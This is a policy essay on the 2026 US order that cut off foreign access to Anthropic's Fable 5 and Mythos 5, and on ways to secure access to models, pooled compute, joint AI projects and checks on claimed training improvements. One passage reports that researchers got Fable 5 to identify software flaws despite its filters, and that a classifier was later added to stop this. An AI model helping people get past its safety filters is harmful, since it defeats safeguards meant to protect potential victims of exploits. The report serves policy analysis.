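Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to models that can find and exploit software flaws. It began in early April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which used the model Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that only American organisations could take part at first.

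On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many suppliers of software that governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that a source gave the *Financial Times* a list of friendly countries that included France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea.

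This was a substantial transfer of restricted capability across borders without a treaty. A company chose the recipients after consulting its own government, and most of them were companies or nonprofits. The announcement did not give the recipients' governments a right to continued access.

### The order of June 12

Also on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government test powerful models before release but expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing system. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

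On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone and left its other models running. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

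The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It tried at least eight, including Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If Anthropic's findings are right, the directive denied people abroad very little that they could not get elsewhere.

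Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in playing the problem down. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards extremely strong. But Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the company with working "to address risks associated with the Covered Models", which implies that there had been risks.

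The order named only the two new models, and some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the restricted model Mythos Preview throughout. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

### Evian and the return of the models

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries and American officials, chiefly Lutnick, discussed a way round it: the United States would let certain "trusted partners" use advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem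 Post. A scheme for companies would have resembled Glasswing with government approval, whereas a scheme for countries might have given allied governments some claim on the United States. The White House said only that it was in touch with its allies and still working on its concerns about the model.

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, on June 26. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed their access.

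When the service returned, it included a new Anthropic classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Foreign customers had no part in the decision to make this change.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration approved, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

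### NATO and the White House list

With NATO leaders due to meet in Ankara on July 7 and 8, allied officials were still pressing for access to Mythos. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, had been testing it for cyber defence and digital espionage, while only a few other countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. The United States was deciding which other NATO members could use the strongest tools for defending their networks. Writing two days before the summit in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official proceedings to barely mention the matter.

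European governments had little to bargain with by then. In late June the EU and several member states had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that they signed while Washington was restricting their access to the best models.

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun to choose which organisations could use new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval, and another linked this to "Gold Eagle", a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when and how widely to release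 their models. CNBC's sources were anonymous, so the exact procedure is uncertain, but the official's denial is hard to reconcile with what had just happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

The administration finished its testing framework in early August and kept it private. People interviewed for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they included any foreign government. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that even American companies struggled to find out who was included. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework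 stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

By December 2026, the phrase "trusted partners" was still used, but mainly as the name of an American programme with a secret membership. The talks at Evian are not known to have produced any public agreement among the G7 governments.

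Allies instead got access case by case. On September 10, 90 days after the American order, an EU spokesman said that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had given vetted partners a newer version, Mythos 5.1, at the start of the month, but the spokesman mentioned only Mythos 5. ENISA also had recent models from OpenAI. It got all of these models by negotiating with the companies, and the American government can presumably still stop access granted this way.

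### Depending on access that another state can end

The harm in June was limited. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, it had been on sale for only three days before that, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. A ministry that had spent years moving its work onto a single model would have suffered far more.

Foreign users lost access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. American researchers found the flaw, an American company disputed how serious it was, and American officials made the decision. A recipient can comply with every term of an agreement and still be cut off because of a problem with the model or a disagreement between the supplier and its government.

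Buying from a second company may not protect a recipient from a government order if both companies are in the same country. A European agency that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in mid-June would have found OpenAI's next model restricted two weeks later. A recipient needs suppliers in different countries, or a model on its own machines, to spread this risk.

The weakness of Anthropic's identity checks may have helped foreigners. Because the company could not tell them apart from Americans, the order also took the models away from American customers, who had reason to complain to Washington. If suppliers learn to verify nationality quickly, a future government could cut off foreigners alone with much less domestic opposition. Allies that ask for stricter identity checks so that they qualify as trusted partners would help build that capability.

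The damage to trust may outlast the interruption. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the Trump administration's programme for exporting American AI as a complete package, from infrastructure to applications. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry, who was at the Commerce Department in 2013, compares the episode to Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance that year. The Obama administration responded with reforms, but Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers. Kerry also counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI. Many of these projects began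 before June 2026, so the cut-off did not cause them, but it gave their supporters a good argument.

### The supplier's influence as a security risk

The US government has itself objected to depending on a supplier that can control its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports.

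A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

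A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because a court can accept that a supplier's influence is a real risk and still find that officials acted on it to punish a critic.

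Foreign recipients have more reason to worry than the Pentagon does. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might impose conditions on how the military used its model. A foreign ministry has the same fear, and must also consider what the supplier's government might order the supplier to do. American officials can put legal pressure on Anthropic when they disagree with it, as they did throughout 2026, while a foreign ministry can do little except stop buying. If such a ministry decides to exclude a hosted American model from sensitive work, it could cite the American appeals court's reasoning as a respectable precedent.

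### What guarantees would cost the supplier

A foreign customer's contract guaranteeing access would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same day, even though it thought the order was a misunderstanding. **Binding access rights** therefore have to bind the supplier's government, through a treaty or a law. The enforceable guarantees that Bioni and colleagues want from the G7 would be of this kind. A supplier state might promise to restrict a partner's access only on listed grounds, and only after showing its evidence to the partner's experts.

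Two American proposals contain parts of such a system. Kerry wants the US government to work with trusted partners in the G7 and to review the safety of leading models through the international network of safety institutes, so allied experts could see the evidence early. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the executive restricts a model. His main concern is abuse of power at home, and a foreign ministry would benefit directly only if it could bring a case itself.

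These rights would mean that the supplier state could no longer act within hours on secret information. If a flaw turned out to be serious, foreign users would still have access to the model while experts examined the evidence. Negotiators could add an exception for national security emergencies, but the June order cited national security, so an exception that broad would have allowed the cut-off that allies want to prevent.

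**Continuity clauses** set terms for how access ends. They might require notice, written reasons, an older model to fall back on, and help with moving to another supplier. With a 30-day notice period, nobody would have lost Fable 5 in June, because the government lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them, though the talks might have gone more slowly without the pressure of a shutdown. During the notice period, the supplier must keep serving a model that its government considers unsafe. It could reduce that risk by tightening the filters or limiting the service to hospitals, power companies and other essential users. Keeping older models available is a smaller concession, though it ties up chips that the supplier could use elsewhere. Anthropic did this in June without any obligation to foreign governments. The older models were enough for many ordinary uses but less help to a defender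 who needed Mythos to find flaws that other models miss.

**Locally hosted copies** vary widely in how much protection they offer. If an American company runs the model in a European data centre, requests can stay in Europe, but the company must still obey American orders. The June order applied to people by nationality, wherever they were, so the location of the servers would not have helped.

A stronger arrangement puts encrypted weights on the recipient's own machines, which can run the model only with a digital key that the supplier periodically renews. The supplier need not see any requests, so it gives up most of its monitoring. It can still end access by refusing to renew the key, so a key that lasts six months works like six months' notice. The supplier also can't fix problems quickly. For example, a copy without a live connection would have kept running without the classifier that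 Anthropic added in June until someone installed the update. The arrangement depends on the hardware keeping the weights secret from the recipient, who has physical access to it.

Handing over usable weights would end the risk of a cut-off, but Fable 5's weights are especially hard to share because the restricted model, Mythos 5, uses the same ones. A recipient could run them without the classifiers and would probably have much of Mythos 5. A supplier may therefore be willing to sell the filtered service to almost anyone but still refuse to give the weights to a close ally.

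An agreement could instead place a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, which would release it if the supplier cut off access without good cause. The copy would have to be outside the supplier's jurisdiction before any dispute began, since an export order could otherwise block its release. The supplier would therefore take on most of the risk as soon as it deposited the copy, and would have to trust the third party's security and its judgement of what counted as good cause.

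The recipient can also protect itself, without needing the supplier's agreement, by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own hardware. CNBC reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 when it appeared in July. It was still well behind the best closed models in the British and American test of browser attacks, so it would be a poor substitute for Mythos but reasonable for office work. Keeping such a backup doesn't expose the supplier's secrets, but it does reduce the supplier's leverage somewhat, because a threat to withdraw a model matters less to a customer that already has a tolerable replacement running.

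## Pooled computing power and jointly owned AI projects

A backup model is useful only to a country that has chips to run it, and a country that wants to train its own model needs thousands of chips working together. A supplier can help by selling or donating chips, paying for time on a commercial cloud, or opening a data centre that several states share. States can also set up a joint project to train a model.

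Dennis and colleagues expect leading AI states to resist buying chips for other governments, because those states want to accumulate chips themselves. The researchers see better prospects for shared pools and for subsidies to particular developers. They also consider helping recipients make their own chips, but single companies dominate several stages of chipmaking, as the Dutch firm ASML does with lithography machines. A newcomer would probably do better at packaging chips or running data centres.

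### Who controls the hardware

| Arrangement | Who controls the hardware | Who can cut it off | How the recipient can check capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold or donated | The recipient | Usually nobody at once, but the supplier can withhold spare parts and newer chips | Count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the maker's list, and run a benchmark (a standard test job) on the whole cluster |
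| Cloud credits | The cloud company | The company, its government, or whoever pays for the credits | Run benchmarks at unannounced times and log every failed or delayed job |
| Shared data centre | The operator, under the host country's laws | The operator or the host state, and the chip supplier over a longer period | Inspect the inventory, the uptime records and the waiting times |
| Joint project | The project's operator, probably in the largest member's territory | The host state, and over time any member that supplies essential parts | Make the same checks as for a shared data centre, and read the logs of the training run |

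Cloud credits suit a recipient that needs capacity quickly and does not want to buy hardware. Dennis and colleagues distinguish infrastructure services, which give users direct virtual access to the chips, from platform services, which give them ready-made tools and hide the underlying hardware. Platforms are easier for beginners, but a recipient must be able to run its own programs on the hardware to test it properly.

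Chips located in the recipient's own territory give it more independence, but not for long. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge points out that the best chips become outdated so quickly that they are hard to stockpile, and the supplier can refuse to sell the next ones.

Belfield also proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity and tracks it from factory to destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. He wants the registry mainly to catch smuggling, but a recipient could also use it to confirm that its chips are genuine and that the supplier has not promised them to somebody else.

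### From promised chips to usable compute

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The number of chips in an agreement is a poor predictor of how many operations a recipient will get.

Suppose a supplier promises 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Belfield gives that number for the cluster on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model, using about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 16,000 of them could perform 1.58 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 1.23 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

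No real cluster gets near that total. Machines fail and need maintenance, so the cluster is available for only part of the time. Even while it is running, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and the share of peak speed that they achieve is their utilisation. The calculation is:

usable compute = chips × peak speed × time × availability × utilisation

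A well-run large training job might reach 40 per cent utilisation. The table shows how the same 16,000 chips perform under better and worse conditions.

| Availability | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Days needed to match Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 77 |
| 80% | 40% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 91 |
| 95% | 25% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 123 |
| 80% | 25% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 146 |

The worst case delivers about half as much computing power as the best, even though the supplier provides the promised number of chips in both. With 80 per cent availability and good utilisation, the recipient's time runs out about a day before it can finish training a model of Llama 3's size.

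Availability is mostly the operator's responsibility. Utilisation depends partly on the network between the chips, which the supplier builds, and partly on the recipient's software, so each side can blame the other when it is low. To avoid this dispute, the two could agree before signing on a reference program and the minimum speed at which the cluster must run it, both on delivery and in later spot checks.

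The test has to use the whole cluster at once. Belfield describes chips with deliberately limited networking, which a state might export to countries it does not trust with ordinary ones. Each chip would pass a test on its own, but the recipient could not combine them for a very large training run. Distance between sites can have a similar effect. In one experiment Belfield cites, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread over separate locations. If the same slowdown applied to the 16,000 chips, the best case would take 131 to 177 days instead of 77.

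An agreement that promises a computing speed instead of a number of chips should state the numerical precision and rule out shortcuts that training seldom uses. For example, Nvidia's headline speed for the H100 is twice the figure used here because it assumes one such shortcut, skipping zeros.

The recipient can also read the electricity meter. Belfield lists the Llama 3 site at 27 megawatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A partner in a shared data centre would notice if the site drew only half the expected power, though the meter would not show what the chips were computing. None of these checks would reveal other chips that the supplier had kept out of the agreement. Finding those would require accounting for all the compute the supplier uses.

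### EuroHPC, a working pool

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating states. Computing centres in different countries host and run them. According to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC manages 35 per cent of the time on its smaller machines and up to 50 per cent on larger ones.

Researchers, public authorities and companies can apply if they are based in the EU or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. Eligibility can also depend on who paid for the machine. British users, for example, can apply to use machines bought under Horizon 2020, an EU research programme that Britain helped to fund before it left the EU. Access is free, but reviewers assess each application, and successful users must report on what they did.

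LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, has two cut-off dates for regular applications in 2026: 30 March and 4 September. Work starts within four months of the cut-off, and an allocation lasts a year. A team that missed the March date by a day might wait nine months to start. EuroHPC JU measures computing time in node-hours, where a node is one server with several chips, and sets a maximum for each machine.

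Companies that want to develop AI have separate routes. EXCELLERAT, a European supercomputing project, describes a "Playground" for beginners and a "Fast Lane" for experienced users who need up to 50,000 chip-hours. The 16,000-chip cluster in the example would use up 50,000 chip-hours in just over three hours. The Fast Lane is suitable for adapting an existing model but far too small for training a leading one, since matching Llama 3 takes about 30 million chip-hours in the best case.

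The largest EuroHPC machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In November 2025 it reached 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard supercomputer test, which uses a higher precision than AI training. On the same test, LUMI reached about 38 per cent of that speed and Leonardo, in Italy, about 24 per cent. JUPITER alone could train a model of Llama 3's size if it did nothing else for a few months, but it has to serve scientists in many fields. EuroHPC JU warns applicants that high demand may limit availability on some parts of its systems.

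The EU wants much more computing capacity. In January 2026 it authorised EuroHPC to support "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train the most advanced models (European Commission, *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*, 2026). The call for bids opened on 30 July. It covers up to seven sites and about €30 billion of investment (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), so they will add no capacity in 2026.

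The financing offers some protection against a supplier that delivers too little. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that public authorities commit in advance to buying computing time once a site works, but will not pay for construction. The EU's purchases can be worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. Private partners must raise the money first, so they bear most of the risk that a site opens late. So far the EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

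The sites would still leave Europe partly dependent on the United States. Stan notes that the chips will be American. The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies be major early customers, and Open Future found that the services they run there may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. A European operator would not have to obey a US government order to an American cloud company, but it could not replace its chips if Washington blocked their sale.

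### Two designs for a joint project

EuroHPC's users get computing time and keep control of their own research, whereas the members of a joint project have to decide together what to train and what to do with the result.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. The Collaborative could buy access from existing developers or pay them to build suitable systems, so it would not need to own a data centre. The closest precedents are Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel.

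The Collaborative could serve people whom commercial AI neglects, for example because it handles their languages badly or costs too much. A second possible purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to give powerful AI to a broad coalition. Membership would then reward states that accept strict regulation or limits on military AI, and a capable neutral coalition might make it less disastrous for any one state to lose an AI race. The first purpose may need only a modest model and good training for local users. The second requires a model that can compete with the best, which is far more expensive and dangerous to share.

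Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. The data centre would be in the United States, and American agencies would run its security. The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance. They would pay for each larger cluster only if the last one had gone well. Members could use the resulting model over a network or through a licensed host in each country. After a training run, the project could pass its chips to those hosts and buy newer ones.

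Belfield sees the F-35 fighter programme as the nearest precedent. Its allies belong to three tiers, which determine how much each country pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield ranks the allied project ahead of a purely American project and a private one on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements.

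A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to regulate frontier AI properly. Countries that make advanced chips and the equipment for them would sell large quantities only to states that an international agency had found to be doing so. A state that failed could qualify again later. The agreement would need few active members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. It would also give suppliers leverage that bargains over model weights lack, because they could always withhold the next delivery.

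Belfield accepts that his scheme would encourage smuggling, and that states left outside might resent a division like the one between nuclear powers and everyone else. He answers that American export controls already create both problems, and that his scheme would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way back in. That answer is stronger for a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which might gain a clear way to get more chips, than for China, which would have to trust an agency made up of American allies.

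### What ITER's members own

Neither proposal specifies what a member could take when it leaves. Ho and colleagues suggest that members of a separate AI safety project could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The members of the ITER fusion project, which include China, Russia and the United States, have worked out such rules in detail. They are building an experimental reactor in France under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006).

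The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent, including staff on loan from a member. It must give every member a free, irrevocable licence to use those inventions for fusion research. A member owns what it invents but must give the others a similar free licence for publicly funded research. Commercial use needs a separate licence, on terms no worse than those outsiders get. Members and the organization can also license inventions to third parties from non-member countries, but only under rules that the Council must adopt unanimously.

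The rules give members weaker rights to the trade secrets that other members and their contractors bring to the project. The organization may use these secrets to build and run the reactor, but their owner only has to make its "best efforts" to sell the other members a licence or the finished part. AI companies would probably insist on a similar exception for their training methods, in which case members would share the model but might not learn how to build its successor.

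The Council must agree unanimously to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change how members share the costs or admit a new member. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, takes a vote weighted by contributions.

Weighting votes by money would cause trouble in a project with one dominant funder. Suppose one state pays 60 per cent and four others pay 10 per cent each. If a simple majority of the money decides, the largest state wins every vote alone. If each state has one vote, three small states can decide how to spend the largest one's money. If decisions require a majority of both money and members, the largest state needs the support of two others but keeps a veto. Belfield doubts that Washington would accept any formula under which it could lose, and expects it to consult its allies and then decide.

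| | Frontier AI Collaborative | US-led allied partnership | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the result? | Undecided, and a developer might keep ownership of a model it supplies | Undecided, though the project would train and hold the model | The organization or the member that made it |
| Who may use it? | Members and underserved groups, perhaps only under safety rules | Members, with the greatest access for the United States | All members, free of charge for public fusion research |
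| How do members vote? | Undecided | The United States decides after consultation | Unanimously on major questions, otherwise by contribution if consensus fails |
| What does a departing member keep? | Undecided | Undecided | Its existing licences |

ITER members other than the host could not give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs and, if it leaves after the reactor starts operating, its share of the dismantling costs. But it keeps its licences, so it can still use inventions the project produced while it was a member.

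An AI project could not copy that last rule unchanged, because a licence only gives permission to use a model. A state that had always used the joint model over a network would leave with the right to run it but without the weights it needed to do so. A state that held a copy would keep the full capability, and the others would have to rely on its promise to use the model peacefully. The members could agree that a departing state keeps every model finished before its withdrawal takes effect, at a licensed site that inspectors can still visit, and receives no later ones. Ten years is also much too long a commitment in a field where Belfield expects a new generation every year or two.

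Under another clause of the ITER agreement, members do not have to transfer technology if doing so would violate their own export control laws. A joint AI project with the same clause would give its members little protection from an order like the one that stopped Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The case against a joint project

On the trends Belfield uses, a single leading training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and a cluster usually costs about ten times as much as one run on it. The combined budget of all seven European gigafactories would not cover such a cluster. Pooling spreads the debt over several governments, and building in stages lets them stop if the results disappoint. But pooling does not guarantee that costs stay under control, and Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for overruns. His case for pooling also assumes that progress will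 keep requiring more compute, so better algorithms would weaken it.

Committees may also move too slowly. The Commission planned to open the gigafactory call in the first quarter of 2026 but was four months late, and the sites will need about two more years. By then the leading companies may be one or two generations ahead. Belfield would let the United States decide, which would be quicker but would give allies less reason to pay. He also thinks some delay is healthy, because members need evidence to persuade each other, while a small secret group can take a great risk on very little evidence. ITER's division between major and routine decisions might preserve some of that benefit without delaying daily work.

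A successful project would concentrate power. Belfield estimates that it might reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, especially if it had first claim on new chips. He counters that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that Congress, the courts and several allied governments would watch a joint project more closely. This argument is only partly convincing if the allies have no vote. Their main protection would be the threat to withdraw money, staff or chip-making equipment, and Belfield doubts that Asian allies could use that threat freely, because they depend on the United States for defence. He also notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the wartime Manhattan Project and were then denied access to the bomb.

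Sharing the model also gives more people the means to misuse it. Ho and colleagues doubt that a Collaborative could spread the benefits of general-purpose AI widely without spreading dangerous abilities. They suggest restricting the movement of weights and excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Chip-based limits on use might reduce the risk from any copies members receive. Belfield proposes that inspectors monitor each licensed host for copying and dangerous modifications, much as inspectors monitor nuclear power plants.

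Good security would also change how the researchers work. When Belfield wrote, no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms without their phones, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive some people away. Losing people would be especially damaging to an allied project, since one of its main attractions is the talent that Britain, Canada and others could bring.

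## Sharing algorithms and research methods

A state with enough chips and engineers still needs to know how to train a good model. That knowledge is harder to transfer than a file, and harder for the recipient to verify.

### What a recipient needs to repeat a method

Some developers now publish a lot about their methods. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes in more than 100 pages how the company trained a reasoning model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text with about 8,000 chips.

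| What to hand over | What it includes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs that prepare the data, divide the work among the chips and restart it after a failure | The recipient writes its own version, and small differences change the result |
| Architecture | The number and size of the model's layers and how they connect | The recipient credits the method with a gain that came from the design |
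| Data recipe | Sources, filters, and the share of each kind of text | The method works on the supplier's data but not on the recipient's |
| Settings | Numbers that engineers choose before training, and how to change them for larger models | A good method looks useless |
| Failed experiments | What the supplier tried and dropped, with the results | The recipient pays to repeat the same mistakes |
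| Know-how | How to recognise a run that is going wrong, and which measurements to trust | The team has instructions but cannot diagnose a fault |

Settings can matter as much as the method itself. Two of the most important belong to the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's weights after each batch of text. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate in a recipe that many researchers had copied, and a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. Even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, the standard choice.

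A list of the final settings is therefore not enough. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends that researchers report every learning rate and weight decay they tried, the number of trials, how they chose the final settings, and whether they put as much effort into tuning the methods they compared theirs with. A treaty annex could require the same information in almost the same words.

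Sharing the results of failed experiments saves the recipient money. Microsoft AI's model is a mixture of experts: some of its layers contain many small networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The company also tested a version with experts in every layer. That version was nearly as good as the chosen design by count of arithmetic operations, but the chosen design reached the same quality in about 27 per cent less time. A recipient that knew only the chosen design might spend weeks testing the alternative.

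Know-how often concerns small technical details. Microsoft AI found that the best way to spread tokens evenly among a model's experts could depend on whether the software dropped tokens when an expert was full, even if it dropped very few. It also slightly changed the size of its final model to suit a piece of communications software. A recipient with different chips would have to make such choices again and need to understand the reasons for them.

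In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 known improvements to the training of a small model from written hints. The hints ranged from pseudocode to something like a research paper, and the agents struggled even with detailed ones. This is only weak evidence about a transfer between states, because the experiment did not test human engineers and agents have since become far better at software. Still, a cautious recipient would ask the supplier to send some of its engineers along with the documents.

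### Testing a claimed improvement on small models

Suppose the supplier says that a new method cuts the compute needed for training by a third. The recipient cannot afford to train two leading models to check this, but it can train pairs of small ones, with and without the method. Microsoft AI makes its own design decisions this way, using what it calls a scaling ladder, with eight model sizes from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any single token).

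1. Train models of several sizes with the existing method, called the baseline, and tune its settings. Keep the number of training tokens per parameter the same at every size.
2. Train the same models with the new method, and spend equal effort on tuning.
3. Measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. The loss shows how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.
4. Fit a curve to the baseline's losses, and use it to work out how much compute the baseline would need to match each new model.

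Microsoft AI fits the curve L = A × C^(−α) + E, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants found by the fit. The efficiency gain is the compute the baseline would need divided by the compute the new method used.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. If α = 0.05 and the new method lowers the part of the loss above E by 2 per cent, the baseline would need 0.98^(−1/0.05), or about 1.5, times as much compute to reach the same loss, which matches the supplier's claim. But if the true improvement were 1.5 or 2.5 per cent, the factor would be about 1.35 or 1.66. The recipient should therefore train several copies of each model from different random starting points, to see how much the loss varies by chance.

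Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, ran a test like this on a published improvement to Muon, a newer optimizer. The improvement weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the baseline needed 1.52 times as much compute to match the improved version. When Xin tuned each version separately, it needed only 1.03 times as much. The table gives the difference in loss, in bits per byte of text, at three sizes.

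| Active parameters | Difference with shared settings | Difference after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

A more thorough search at the smallest size reduced the tuned difference to 0.0026. The improvement was real, since the method beat the baseline with all four random starting points, but about nine-tenths of the apparent benefit came from a badly tuned baseline. This can happen without cheating, but a supplier could also choose the shared settings to exaggerate the benefit, so the recipient should always tune the baseline itself. This takes modest computing power. Xin made all 81 runs on one old Nvidia T4 chip, and the longest took about 23 hours.

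A failed replication does not prove that the supplier lied, either. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat an optimizer called Mars, whereas *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other team did its most careful tuning with 100,000 or fewer. Wen's team had 128 chips, which only large batches could fully use, and the other team seems to have used one to eight. A small state with few chips could likewise use smaller batches than a large supplier and fail to reproduce an honest result.

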